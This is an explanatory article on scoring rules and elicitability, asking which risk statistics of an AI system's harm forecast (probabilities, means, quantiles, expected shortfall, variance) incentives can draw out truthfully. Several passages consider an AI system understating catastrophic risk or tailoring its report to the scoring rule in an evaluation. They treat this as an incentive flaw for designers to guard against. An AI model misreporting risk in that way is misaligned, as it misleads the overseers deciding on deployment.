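# Which statistics of an AI system's beliefs about risk can be drawn out by incentives

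## Risk statistics and scoring rules: the background

Information elicitation is the study of incentives for truthful reporting. One party holds a belief about an uncertain quantity, another wants to learn that belief, and a payment, grade or penalty depends on both the report and what later happens. Frongillo and Waggoner place the design of such incentives at the core of the field in their 2024 survey, *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*. Meteorologists, statisticians and economists developed the theory for human forecasters, but very little of it depends on the forecaster being human.

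Suppose the forecaster is an AI system, and people want to know how much harm a deployment could do. They might ask for the probability of a disaster, the average harm, a bad-case figure of the kind banks use, or the worst that could happen. A system with a settled view could answer any of these. For some of them, a simple incentive makes the true answer the system's single best answer, but for others no incentive based on the report and the outcome can do this.

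### One belief and its statistics

Let Y be the harm from the deployment, in millions of dollars. The system gives probability 0.90 to no harm, 0.08 to a harm of 10, 0.015 to a harm of 100 and 0.005 to a harm of 1,000. These probabilities, one for every possible outcome, make up its predictive distribution. We call them a belief without assuming anything about the system's inner life. The system may be able to state the probabilities, or we may only be able to infer them from how it answers and acts.

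| Harm Y | Probability | Probability of this much or less | Harm × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 5 |

A statistic of a distribution is a number, or a list of numbers, computed from it (also called a "functional" or "property" in the literature). The mean is the average harm, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is the sum of the last column, 7.3. More than two thirds of that comes from the outcome to which the system gives a 1 in 200 chance.

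A tail probability is the chance that harm reaches or exceeds a given threshold. The probability of a harm of at least 1,000 is 0.005, and the probability of at least 100 is 0.02.

A quantile instead fixes the probability and gives the threshold. The 99% quantile is the level of harm that Y stays at or below with probability 99%. In the third column, the running total first reaches 0.99 in the row for 100, so the 99% quantile is 100. Banks call this number value at risk. The 90% quantile is not unique, because every number from 0 to 10 fits the definition, so the general theory lets a statistic be a set of values.

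Expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst given share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Here, half of the worst 1% (probability 0.005) has a harm of 1,000 and the other half has a harm of 100, so the expected shortfall is (1,000 + 100) / 2 = 550. Because this distribution is lumpy, an average over cases past a harm threshold depends heavily on whether the threshold itself is included. The average is 325 over all cases of 100 or more, and 1,000 over all cases above 100. Defining the worst cases by share avoids this jump. For the worst 1%, expected shortfall also equals the average of all the quantiles from 99% upwards. It has several other names in finance, of which the most common is conditional value at risk.

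Risk managers like expected shortfall because a quantile may not reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. If the worst outcome in the table were 2,000 instead of 1,000, with the same probability, the 99% quantile would stay at 100 while expected shortfall would rise from 550 to 1,050.

The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. It equals the average of Y² minus the square of the mean, which here is 5,158 − 53.29, or about 5,105. Taking the square root converts this back to millions of dollars and gives a standard deviation of about 71, almost ten times the mean.

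The worst case is the largest harm to which the system assigns a nonzero probability, here 1,000. It is very sensitive to small probabilities. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a harm of 100,000 makes the worst case a hundred times larger but raises the mean by 0.0001.

The table doesn't show the system's second-order beliefs, meaning its uncertainty about a probability or failure rate itself. The system may give 0.005 to the largest harm because long experience shows that such deployments go that wrong once in 200 times. Or it may think the true rate is either zero or 1 in 100, and consider the two equally likely. Both views give the same 0.005 for a single deployment, but the second involves more uncertainty about the rate. People who ask a system how confident it is in its risk estimate are often asking about this uncertainty.

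### Scoring the report

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the observed outcome into a number. Write $S(x, y)$ for the penalty when the report was $x$ and the harm turned out to be $y$; lower is better. (Some authors, Frongillo and Waggoner among them, use rewards and reverse the sign, which changes nothing of substance.) Before the outcome is in, the system cannot know its penalty. It can only average over what it thinks might happen:

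$$0.90\,S(x,0) + 0.08\,S(x,10) + 0.015\,S(x,100) + 0.005\,S(x,1000).$$

This sum is the expected score of the report $x$. A system that wants a low penalty should choose the $x$ that minimizes it. The task is to choose $S$ so that this $x$ is the statistic we want to know.

If the penalty is the squared difference between report and outcome, the best report is the mean, 7.3. If it is the absolute difference, the best report is the median (the 50% quantile), which is 0. So under the absolute penalty, a system can face a potential loss of a billion dollars and honestly report a harm of zero, because that report minimizes its expected penalty. Ziegel (2025) remarks in her lecture slides, *Point predictions and elicitability*, that asking someone for their "best point prediction" is usually not a well-defined task.

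*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much damage this can do with a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A "statistician" knows the process behind the price and always gives its true mean. An "optimist" says 5 every day, and a "pessimist" says 0.05 every day. Under squared error the statistician wins, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. When the penalty is the error divided by the forecast, the optimist beats the statistician, 0.87 to 0.97. The statistician loses to uninformed forecasters under the last two penalties because neither penalty matches the statistic he reports, the mean. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance, or naming a statistic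 in advance and scoring it with a rule that fits.

Fitting has an exact meaning. Let $T(F)$ be the statistic $T$ of the distribution $F$. A scoring rule is strictly consistent for $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F),Y)] < \mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)] \quad \text{for every other report } x,$$

and if this holds for every $F$ in some agreed class of distributions. A statistic is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring rule for it exists.

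The definition requires a strict inequality because a weak one would admit a rule with the same penalty for every report, which gives the system no reason to tell the truth. Ties can also arise when a belief has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite. The expected squared error is then infinite for every report, so the true mean does no better than any other number. Gneiting therefore counts squared error as strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with finite variance.

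The other is the requirement that one rule work for every distribution in the class. Whoever writes the rule does not know what the system believes, so a formula that brings out 550 from a system with the beliefs in the table is useless if it brings out the wrong number from a system with different beliefs. The impossibility results about risk statistics all depend on this requirement. Narrowing the class sometimes avoids them, but it means assuming part of the answer.

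A scoring rule for a probability, or for a whole predictive distribution, is called strictly proper when the true belief is the only report with the best expected score. One option is therefore to ask for the whole distribution, score it with a strictly proper rule and compute every statistic from it. This works well with four possible outcomes, where three reported probabilities are enough because the fourth follows. Gneiting agrees that forecasts should ideally be whole distributions. But real harms can take more than four values, and a full distribution over an open-ended quantity can take infinitely many numbers to write down. Decisions, reporting requirements and plain communication also often call for a single figure, and a score for one figure gives an incentive for that figure only. A system certain of a harm of exactly 7.3 would report the same mean as the system in the table and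 face the same penalty for it, even though the two risks are clearly different.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters at the US Weather Bureau "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than what the weather will do. Brier proposed a score for probabilities that gave them no reason to do so. In 1971 Leonard Savage described the scoring rules that draw out a mean. In 1985 Kent Osband turned to statistics in general and found a condition that every elicitable statistic must meet. This work was never published, but *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) calls it pioneering. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting's paper, published in a journal in 2011, drew the theory together and showed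 that expected shortfall fails Osband's condition. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, this finding caught the attention of people who work on financial risk.

### Best on average can still lose most of the time

Strict consistency concerns only the expected score, so a truthful report can still score worse than a false one in most cases. Suppose the true mean is 7.3 and the probability of no harm is 0.90. Under squared error, when there is no harm, a report of 0 has no penalty and the truthful report has a penalty of 53.29. The truthful report does better only in the remaining 10% of cases, but its penalty can then be much lower. At a harm of 1,000, it is lower by about 14,500. Overall, the truthful report has an expected penalty of about 5,105, against 5,158 for the report of 0, a difference of 53.29.

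No scoring rule can make the truthful report score best every time. Once the outcome is known, the best report under any sensible penalty is the outcome itself, which the system does not know when it reports.

Averaging over many forecasts helps, but slowly when the important outcomes are rare. Over 100 independent deployments, each with the probabilities in the table, a system that always reported 0 would still score better about half the time than one that always reported 7.3. Brier thought that "a little experience" with the score would convince forecasters that they could not beat it by writing down only zeros and ones. That is reasonable for rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions in Brier's example, but a forecaster of disasters could go a whole career without getting enough experience to learn this.

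### What can serve as an incentive for an AI system

A person's penalty might be a loss of money or professional standing. At least four things can serve as the penalty for an AI system, and they place quite different requirements on it.

The simplest is a training loss, the number that a training procedure adjusts a model to reduce. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that scoring rules and loss functions are the same mathematical object. If developers train a model on past cases with squared error, its output moves towards the average outcome for each kind of case, and with absolute error towards the median, provided that the model is flexible enough to represent the answer. This explanation doesn't require assuming that the model wants anything. The theory describes what the output will come to match in the training data, but it doesn't establish that the output reveals a separate belief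 inside the model.

In reinforcement learning, the report is an action and the reward is the negative of the penalty. Training makes well-rewarded reports more likely, but it uses only the reports the system tries and the scores they get. When a harm is as rare as the largest one in the table, nearly all the feedback therefore comes from cases in which nothing went wrong.

In an evaluation, the incentive can affect a system's reports without any further training. A system that tries to do well on tests may read the scoring rule and work out which report has the best expected score. Gneiting's advice to name the rule or the statistic beforehand applies directly here, since a system that has to guess how "expected harm" will be scored may reasonably give a mean, a median or something else.

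The last possibility is to reward a system that has preferences, using whatever it values. This is closest to the setting that economists study. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2025) consider an unmonitored analyst who is free to manipulate a statistical study. They work out what information payments can elicit when they depend on the analyst's report and on trusted data from an independent source. Their analyst is a person, but the argument applies to any reporter that prefers a larger reward to a smaller one. It is much less clear that any present AI system has such a preference than that it has a training loss.

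The basic theory treats all four alike by making two assumptions. The first is that the reporter cares only about its expected score. Such a reporter is indifferent between a certain penalty of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, and it has no stake in what people do with the report, such as cancelling the deployment. The second is that somebody observes the outcome, which requires that the deployment goes ahead and that whoever assigns the score can measure Y. Both assumptions are close to true for tomorrow's rain, because the forecast does not change the weather and everyone knows by the next evening whether it rained. They are much less plausible for forecasts of catastrophe, since a frightening report may stop the deployment that would have tested it, and a large enough disaster could leave nobody to assign the score.

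## Probabilities, averages and quantiles: what can be elicited directly

If the system cares only about its expected score and somebody will observe the outcome, a simple scoring rule can elicit the probability of any event, the average of any number computed from the outcome and, with a small reservation, any quantile. For rare disasters, however, the incentive to report truthfully can be tiny even though the truth is the single best report, and it can take thousands of outcomes to show that a report was wrong.

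### The probability of an event

Let $p$ be the system's probability that the harm will reach 1,000, which is 0.005 in the example, and let $r$ be the probability it reports. The Brier score is squared error applied to an event. The penalty is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The system cannot change the last term. The squared term is zero only at $r=p$, so $p$ is the unique best report, and any other report does worse in expectation by exactly its squared distance from $p$.

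The logarithmic score, or log score, charges $-\ln r$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't. The slope of the expected penalty is

$$\frac{d}{dr}\Big[-p\ln r-(1-p)\ln(1-r)\Big]=\frac{r-p}{r(1-r)}.$$

This derivative is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when it is above, so the expected penalty falls until $r$ reaches $p$ and then rises. A misreport raises the expected penalty by $p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that minimizing the log score on past data is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular way to fit a probability model.

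Some other penalties that look just as sensible do not elicit the system's true belief. Suppose the penalty is the probability the system gave to whatever did not happen, which is $1-r$ if the disaster occurs and $r$ otherwise. The expected penalty is $p+r(1-2p)$, which is linear in $r$, so for any belief $p$ below one half the best report is 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested a score of this kind on 16,015 real forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five weather simulations, and they varied the width of the curve. The simulations agreed with each other too closely, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as their spread. Under four proper scores, the best curve was between 1.62 and 2.41 times as wide as that spread. Under the linear score, which rewards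 the height of the curve at the observed pressure, the best curve was 0.05 times as wide, which amounts to a claim of near certainty.

Scoring forecasters against each other can also reward misreporting. Earthquake researchers have used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which each forecaster bets on the outcome against the average of all the forecasts. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that it is improper with three or more forecasters. Even with two, it gives a forecaster who only wants to maximize the reward a reason to misreport. If the true probability is 0.001 and the rival reports 0.004, a report of 0 scores higher on average than a report of 0.001. Anyone who grades AI systems by their margin over a baseline should check for the same flaw.

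When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, while the log score uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a football example. One forecaster gives 50%, 30% and 20% to a win, draw and loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the second forecaster has the better log score but the worse Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss.

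### One convex function behind every proper score

Savage found a single construction that produces both scores and every other proper one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls it perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules. Start with a strictly convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and set the penalty to

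$$S(r,y)=-\big[G(r)+G'(r)(y-r)\big].$$

The bracket is the height at $y$ of the line that touches the curve at $r$. Because the line is straight, averaging its heights at 1 and 0 with weights $p$ and $1-p$ gives its height at $p$. The system therefore wants the tangent line that is highest at $p$. No tangent can rise above the curve, and only the one drawn at $p$ itself reaches it there. A misreport costs the gap between the curve and the tangent:

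$$G(p)-G(r)-G'(r)(p-r).$$

For $G(p)=p^2-p$ the gap is $(p-r)^2$, and the score is Brier's. For $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the score is logarithmic.

The converse also holds: every proper score comes from a convex function $G$. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line in the belief $p$, and a truthful report gives the lowest of these lines at each $p$. The minimum of many straight lines is a concave curve, and its negative is $G$. Gneiting and Raftery prove this for general outcomes, under mild conditions on infinite penalties. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the version for finitely many outcomes to Savage and to John McCarthy, who published on it in 1956.

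The incentive to report truthfully is stronger where $G$ curves more sharply, because a small misreport lowers the expected score by about $\tfrac12 G''(p)(r-p)^2$. MacKay gives the second derivative as 2 everywhere for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score. The latter is 4 at even odds and about 201 at a probability of 0.005.

Suppose people will cancel the deployment if the reported probability exceeds some cut-off. A misreport changes their decision only if the cut-off lies between the AI's report and its belief. A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, implies that a proper score adds up the damage from wrong decisions over all possible cut-offs, weighting each by $G''$. The Brier score weights them all equally, which is an odd choice for catastrophes, where the relevant cut-offs may all lie below 1%.

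### Weak incentives for rare events

Suppose the system believes the probability is 0.005 but reports 0.0005, understating the risk tenfold. Under the Brier score, this raises its expected penalty by $0.0045^2$, or about 0.00002. If the largest possible penalty were a million dollars, the lie would cost an average of $20, and reporting zero would cost $25.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasts of zero lightly when it is used to rank imperfect forecasts. Serafini and colleagues note that when the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than any forecast above 0.002. They chose 0.001 because it is close to the probability one model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, just before one struck there. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a less extreme example, in which an event has a probability of 10% and a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 25%.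 It concludes that the score encourages forecasts of very small or zero probabilities. The score is still proper, since a forecast of 10% beats both. But no system's beliefs are perfect, and most people would rather have a forecast of twice the true risk of a catastrophe than a forecast of zero.

Under the log score, the penalty for the same tenfold understatement is about 0.007, roughly 350 times as large. Most of that difference is a matter of scale, because multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change which report is best. If the Brier score is rescaled so that both scores penalize small errors near 0.005 equally, the penalty for the understatement is 0.0020 under Brier and 0.0070 under the log score. For an overstatement of the same absolute size, a report of 0.0095, the penalty is 0.0020 under Brier and only 0.0013 under the log score. The log score's real advantage is that it responds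 to ratios, since understating a risk tenfold is a serious error even if both numbers are close to zero.

#### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose one system puts the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 per deployment, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and one of them is right. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 5% chance of seeing no disaster in 3,000 independent deployments. If it is 1 in 10,000, there is a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Keeping the chance of picking the wrong system below 5%, whichever is right, takes about 6,300 outcomes, with three or more disasters counting in favor of the higher estimate. At one deployment a day, that is 17 years. For risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, it would take about 6.3 million outcomes.

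The choice of score matters a little. Under the Brier score, the system that says 1 in 1,000 scores better only if disasters are more frequent than the average of the two reports, 0.00055. Under the log score, a frequency above 0.00039 is enough. Over 6,300 outcomes, that system needs at least four disasters to win under the Brier score and at least three under the log score. If the risk really is 1 in 1,000, the Brier score ranks the wrong system first about 13% of the time, against 5% for the log score.

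Serafini and colleagues did a similar calculation for forecasts of 0.001 and a third of that, with 10,000 outcomes. Their confidence intervals favoured the higher forecast only after more than 12 events, and the lower one only after fewer than 2. The higher forecast implies 10 events on average, so even if it were exactly right, this method would favour it only about one time in five. Most of the remaining cases would be inconclusive.

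#### Larger stakes and unbounded penalties

Raising the stakes can outweigh a competing interest or the effort of thinking carefully. But for the tenfold understatement to lose one unit on average, the Brier score must be multiplied by about 49,000. An honest system would then lose nearly 49,000 units if the disaster happened, which few reporters could cover. Larger stakes also don't reduce the number of outcomes needed, because they multiply the noise as much as the signal. The stakes must stay proportional to the score, and MacKay warns that a bonus for beating some threshold generally destroys propriety.

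If every penalty lies between 0 and 1, and the system believes a disaster has probability $p$, understating that risk can raise its expected penalty by at most $p$, because a lower report never raises the penalty when nothing happens and can only hurt when the disaster occurs. With a belief of 0.005, the limit is 0.005. The Brier score falls far short of this limit, and a designer can get closer by putting all the weight on low cut-offs. Spreading the weight evenly between 0 and 1%, with the same maximum of a million dollars, raises the average cost of the tenfold understatement from $20 to about $1,000. However, the score then no longer distinguishes a report of 2% from a report of 50%, unless the designer leaves some weight on higher cut-offs.

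The log score avoids the limit because its penalty is unbounded. A system that reports zero for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers the log score for high-impact, low-probability events and gives drought in the UK as an example of a rare event. It answers critics of the heavy penalty by arguing that nobody should assign zero probability to something possible. This is persuasive as advice to a forecaster but less so as a basis for evaluation, because one false zero gives a system an infinitely bad average even if its other 10,000 reports are excellent. Even when no system reports a false zero, a few surprising events can decide the ranking.

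Capping the log penalty can reward a system for reporting zero when it believes a risk is small but real, and this is the lie it would be most important to prevent. If an evaluator caps the penalty at $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, a system that believes the probability is 0.002 has an expected penalty of 0.0144 if it reports truthfully and 0.0138 if it reports zero. Zero is the best report for every belief below about 0.0027. A floor on reports works better. If the lowest permitted report is 1 in 10,000, the penalty cannot exceed 9.2, a system with a belief above the floor still does best to report that belief, and a system with a lower belief does best to report the floor.

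For earthquakes, MacKay proposes an asymmetric score. In penalty form, the penalty is $r$ whether or not there is an earthquake, plus a further $-\ln r$ if there is one. The expected penalty, $r-p\ln r$, is lowest at $r=p$. Raising the report from one in a million to one in ten adds almost 0.1 to the penalty in either case, but reduces the further penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 (the log of a million) to 2.3 (the log of ten). This trade-off is easy to explain to a person, but the incentive is almost the same as under the log score. The tenfold understatement again raises the expected penalty by about 0.007.

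### Averages, including the harm above a threshold

Squared error can elicit the expected value of any number $f(Y)$ that people can compute from the outcome $Y$, not only the average harm, provided that the variance of $f(Y)$ is finite. If the penalty for reporting $x$ is $(x-f(Y))^2$, its expected value is $(x-\mathbb{E}[f(Y)])^2$ plus the variance of $f(Y)$. The variance doesn't depend on $x$, so the best report is $\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]$. If $f(Y)$ is 1 when the disaster happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is the Brier score. With $f(Y)=Y^2$, the best report in the example is 5,158.

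For catastrophic risk, a particularly useful choice is the harm above a fixed threshold, $\max(Y-100,\,0)$. In the example it is 900 with probability 0.005 and zero otherwise, so its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-100,\,0)]=0.005\times 900=4.5.$$

The answer to a second question, about the probability of a harm above 100, is 0.005. Dividing the expected excess of 4.5 by 0.005 shows that such harms exceed the threshold by 900 on average. Both questions have strictly consistent scores because people fix the threshold in advance. Expected shortfall looks similar, but its threshold depends on the system's own belief, and no score can elicit it on its own.

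The drawback is that the observed average is noisy. The harm above 100 has a standard deviation of about 63, fourteen times its average, so even after 20,000 deployments the observed average would typically miss the true one by about 10%.

Savage's construction also provides a way to elicit the mean when the variance is infinite and squared error fails. For any strictly convex function $\phi$, the penalty

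$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

has the mean as its best report whenever the expected values exist, and a misreport again costs the gap between a curve and its tangent. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Ziegel points out that $\phi(y)=y^2/(1+|y|)$, which grows only in proportion to $y$ for large outcomes, works for every distribution with a finite mean. If the mean itself is infinite, there is no finite number to report.

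### Quantiles and intervals

A quantile needs a penalty that treats errors in the two directions differently. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, the pinball loss (also called the check loss) charges

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y>x,\\ (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y\le x.\end{cases}$$

At the 99% level, each million of harm above the report adds 0.99 to the penalty, and each million below it adds 0.01. The system therefore does best to report a figure high enough that the harm rarely exceeds it.

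To see where the best report lies, raise $x$ slightly. If the harm turns out to be at or below $x$, which has probability $F(x)$, the penalty grows at the rate $1-\alpha$. Otherwise it shrinks at the rate $\alpha$. The expected penalty therefore changes at the rate

$$(1-\alpha)F(x)-\alpha\,(1-F(x))=F(x)-\alpha.$$

It falls as long as $F(x)$ is below $\alpha$ and rises once $F(x)$ is above it. The turning point is the quantile. In the running example, three possible reports of the 99% quantile have these penalties:

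| Harm Y | Probability | Penalty for reporting 10 | Penalty for reporting 100 | Penalty for reporting 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 89.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 980.1 | 891 | 0 |
| **Expected penalty** | | **6.33** | **5.43** | **9.93** |

The true quantile, 100, has the lowest expected penalty. Between 10 and 100 the expected penalty falls by only 0.01 for each extra million reported, because $F(x)$ is 0.98 there, just below 0.99. Incentives near an extreme quantile are always weak like this, because they depend only on the small probability left in the tail, which is about 1% for the 99% quantile.

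When $F(x)$ equals $\alpha$ over a range, the expected penalty is constant there and the quantile is not unique. This happens at the 90% level in the example, where every report from 0 to 10 has an expected penalty of 6.57. The system has no reason to prefer one of these reports to another, though it does worse with any report outside the range. Strict consistency for a single number therefore requires a class of distributions with unique quantiles. Distributions that spread their probability smoothly, without gaps, always have unique quantiles.

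Replacing the reported harm $x$ and the actual harm $y$ in the pinball loss with $g(x)$ and $g(y)$, for any strictly increasing function $g$, leaves the best report at the same quantile. A logarithmic $g$ keeps one enormous harm from dominating the average score. Ziegel notes that a bounded $g$ works for every distribution with a unique quantile, including one whose mean is infinite.

That robustness is also a drawback, because a quantile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the worst outcome in the example rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 at the same probability, the mean rises from 7.3 to about 5,002, and the average harm above 100 rises from 4.5 to about 5,000. The system's expected pinball loss rises to about 4,950, but its best report is still 100, so the larger penalty gives it no incentive to reveal the larger disaster.

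Banks have long experience with quantile forecasts, and they often judge them by whether losses exceed the forecast about as often as they should, rather than by pinball loss. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) shows that these two standards can favor different forecasts. It compares three models that forecast the 1% quantile of daily returns on a large US stock-index future from 2008 to 2022. A model that used price movements within the day had the lowest average pinball loss, 4.02. A simple model that took the quantile of the past 250 trading days had the highest, 5.11, but it was the only one to pass the paper's calibration test, which checks whether forecasts match outcomes on average. The simple model reacts slowly when a crisis begins, yet a regulator who relied on the test alone would accept it and reject the two better models.

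Two quantiles make an interval. For a central 95% interval from $l$ to $u$, the system reports its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) scores the interval by adding the two pinball losses. The version that Gneiting and Raftery recommend is the same up to a constant factor and is easier to read. With $\alpha$ now standing for the probability left outside the interval (here 0.05), the penalty is the width $u-l$, which applies whatever the outcome, plus $2/\alpha$ (here 40) times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

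In the example, the honest 95% interval runs from 0 to 10 and has an expected penalty of 262. Extending the interval to 100 would raise the expected penalty to 280. The honest interval is exactly what the question asked for, but it leaves out a 2% chance of a harm of 100 or more.

Gneiting and Raftery also tested whether it would be enough to seek the narrowest intervals that contain the outcome 95% of the time. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose volatility changes from step to step. The true 95% intervals had an average width of 4.00. Another method achieved the same coverage with an average width of 3.79, partly by shrinking the interval to a single point whenever uncertainty was highest. Coverage and width alone would favor this method, but the interval score gives it a larger average penalty, 10.64 against 9.55 for the true intervals, because its misses come when outcomes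 are most spread out.

### Expectiles

An expectile is the best report under a loss that combines the lopsided weights of the pinball loss with squared error. At level $\tau$, the penalty is $\tau(y-x)^2$ if the harm $y$ exceeds the report $x$ and $(1-\tau)(x-y)^2$ otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$ the best report is the mean. At $\tau=0.99$ it is the point where the average amount by which the harm exceeds the report is 1/99 of the average amount by which the harm falls short of it. The 99% expectile does depend on the size of the disaster. In the example it is about 334, and it rises to about 332,000 if the worst outcome moves to 1,000,000.

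Expectiles at levels of one half and above are also coherent, in the sense used in financial mathematics. Coherence requires, among other things, that the measured risk of two pooled positions never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a requirement that quantiles can violate. But Ziegel lists expectiles under "not a solution" to the problem of eliciting expected shortfall. They measure something different, and an expectile of 334 lacks the plain meaning that a quantile has.

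### Scoring the whole distribution

If one number leaves out too much, people can ask for the whole predictive distribution. The log score can then use the probability density at the observed outcome, but it has two drawbacks for forecasts of harm. It ignores how much probability the forecast put near the outcome, so when the harm is 1,000, a forecast concentrated around 990 may score no better than one concentrated around 10. Densities are also poorly suited to distributions that put a lump of probability on one value, as almost any forecast of harm does at zero. Gneiting and Raftery report this problem in a 2005 forecasting competition, where the log score encouraged artificially high densities on the exact values that the outcomes could take.

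The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids both problems. For every threshold $z$, the reported distribution $F$ implies a probability $F(z)$ that harm will be at or below $z$. The CRPS takes the Brier score of each of these probabilities and adds them up over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the harm was at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. Any distribution other than the true belief gives wrong probabilities over some range of thresholds, so the score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. If the report puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS becomes the absolute error, so systems that give distributions can be compared directly with systems that give single figures. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that the sum can run over quantile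 levels instead of thresholds, with the pinball loss in place of the Brier score. The interval score uses only two of those levels.

A truthful system with the beliefs in the example has an expected CRPS of 7.14. Its penalty is 0.16 when no harm occurs and 986 when the harm is 1,000. As with the Brier score, errors about rare events add little to the expected penalty, so asking for the whole distribution doesn't guarantee a careful answer about the tail. If the system again understates the probability of the largest harm tenfold, and moves the missing 0.0045 to "no harm", the implied probabilities are wrong by 0.0045 at every threshold from 0 to 1,000. This raises the expected penalty by $1{,}000\times0.0045^2$, or about 0.02, which is less than a third of 1%.

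Designers can give some thresholds more weight than others, for example those above 100. Gneiting and Raftery note that a weighted CRPS stays strictly proper for every distribution, even one with an infinite mean, if the total weight is finite and no range of thresholds has zero weight. The weights don't change the best report for a system that knows its belief and maximizes its expected score, but they matter for real systems, whose reports are always somewhat wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so the choice of weights affects which errors count most.

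## Why variance and expected shortfall cannot be elicited alone

Means, quantiles and event probabilities can each be elicited with a suitable penalty, but variance and expected shortfall cannot be elicited alone. For any formula that scores a reported variance or expected shortfall against the outcome, there is some belief for which the true value is not the system's single best answer. The short proof relies only on the fact that an expected penalty is a weighted average.

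### Mixing two beliefs

Suppose an inspection tomorrow will leave the system with one of two beliefs about the harm, $F$ or $G$. Today it expects $F$ with probability $\lambda$ and $G$ with probability $1-\lambda$. Its belief today is therefore a mixture, $H=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G$, which gives every outcome the weighted average of its probabilities under $F$ and $G$. Expected penalties average in the same way:

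$$\mathbb{E}_H[S(x,Y)]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_G[S(x,Y)].$$

Now suppose $S$ is strictly consistent for a statistic that has the same value $t$ under $F$ and $G$. Reporting anything other than $t$ makes both terms on the right larger, so $t$ is also the only best report under $H$. Because $S$ is strictly consistent, $t$ must then be the value of the statistic under $H$ too.

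A level set is the set of all beliefs that share one value of a statistic, and it is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. An elicitable statistic must therefore have convex level sets, at least for mixtures that belong to the agreed class of beliefs. In the inspection example, if the system will report 10 whatever the inspection finds, it must also report 10 today. Osband found this convexity condition in 1985. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) notes that Weber studied the same condition in 2006 to find out which risk measures stay consistent over time.

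The mean and quantiles both pass this test. For example, mixing two beliefs with a mean of 7.3 gives a belief with a mean of 7.3. Researchers still use the test to screen new risk measures. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) examines quantiles whose probability level depends on the size of the loss. These always pass if the level falls as the loss grows, but may fail otherwise.

### The counterexample for variance

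A system certain of a harm of 0 and a system certain of a harm of 100 both have a variance of 0. A system that gives each of these harms a 50% chance has a variance of 2,500, because its mean is 50 and the outcome is always 50 away from it. Mixing two beliefs with the same variance can therefore produce a belief with a different variance. This means the level sets of the variance are not convex, so no scoring rule is strictly consistent for it.

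The contradiction is also easy to see directly. To get the truth from the two certain systems, a rule needs

$$S(0,0)<S(2500,0)\quad\text{and}\quad S(0,100)<S(2500,100).$$

Averaging the two inequalities shows that the system with the even chance expects a lower penalty for reporting 0 than for reporting 2,500. Any rule that leads systems with no uncertainty to report truthfully therefore also gives a very uncertain system an incentive to report no uncertainty.

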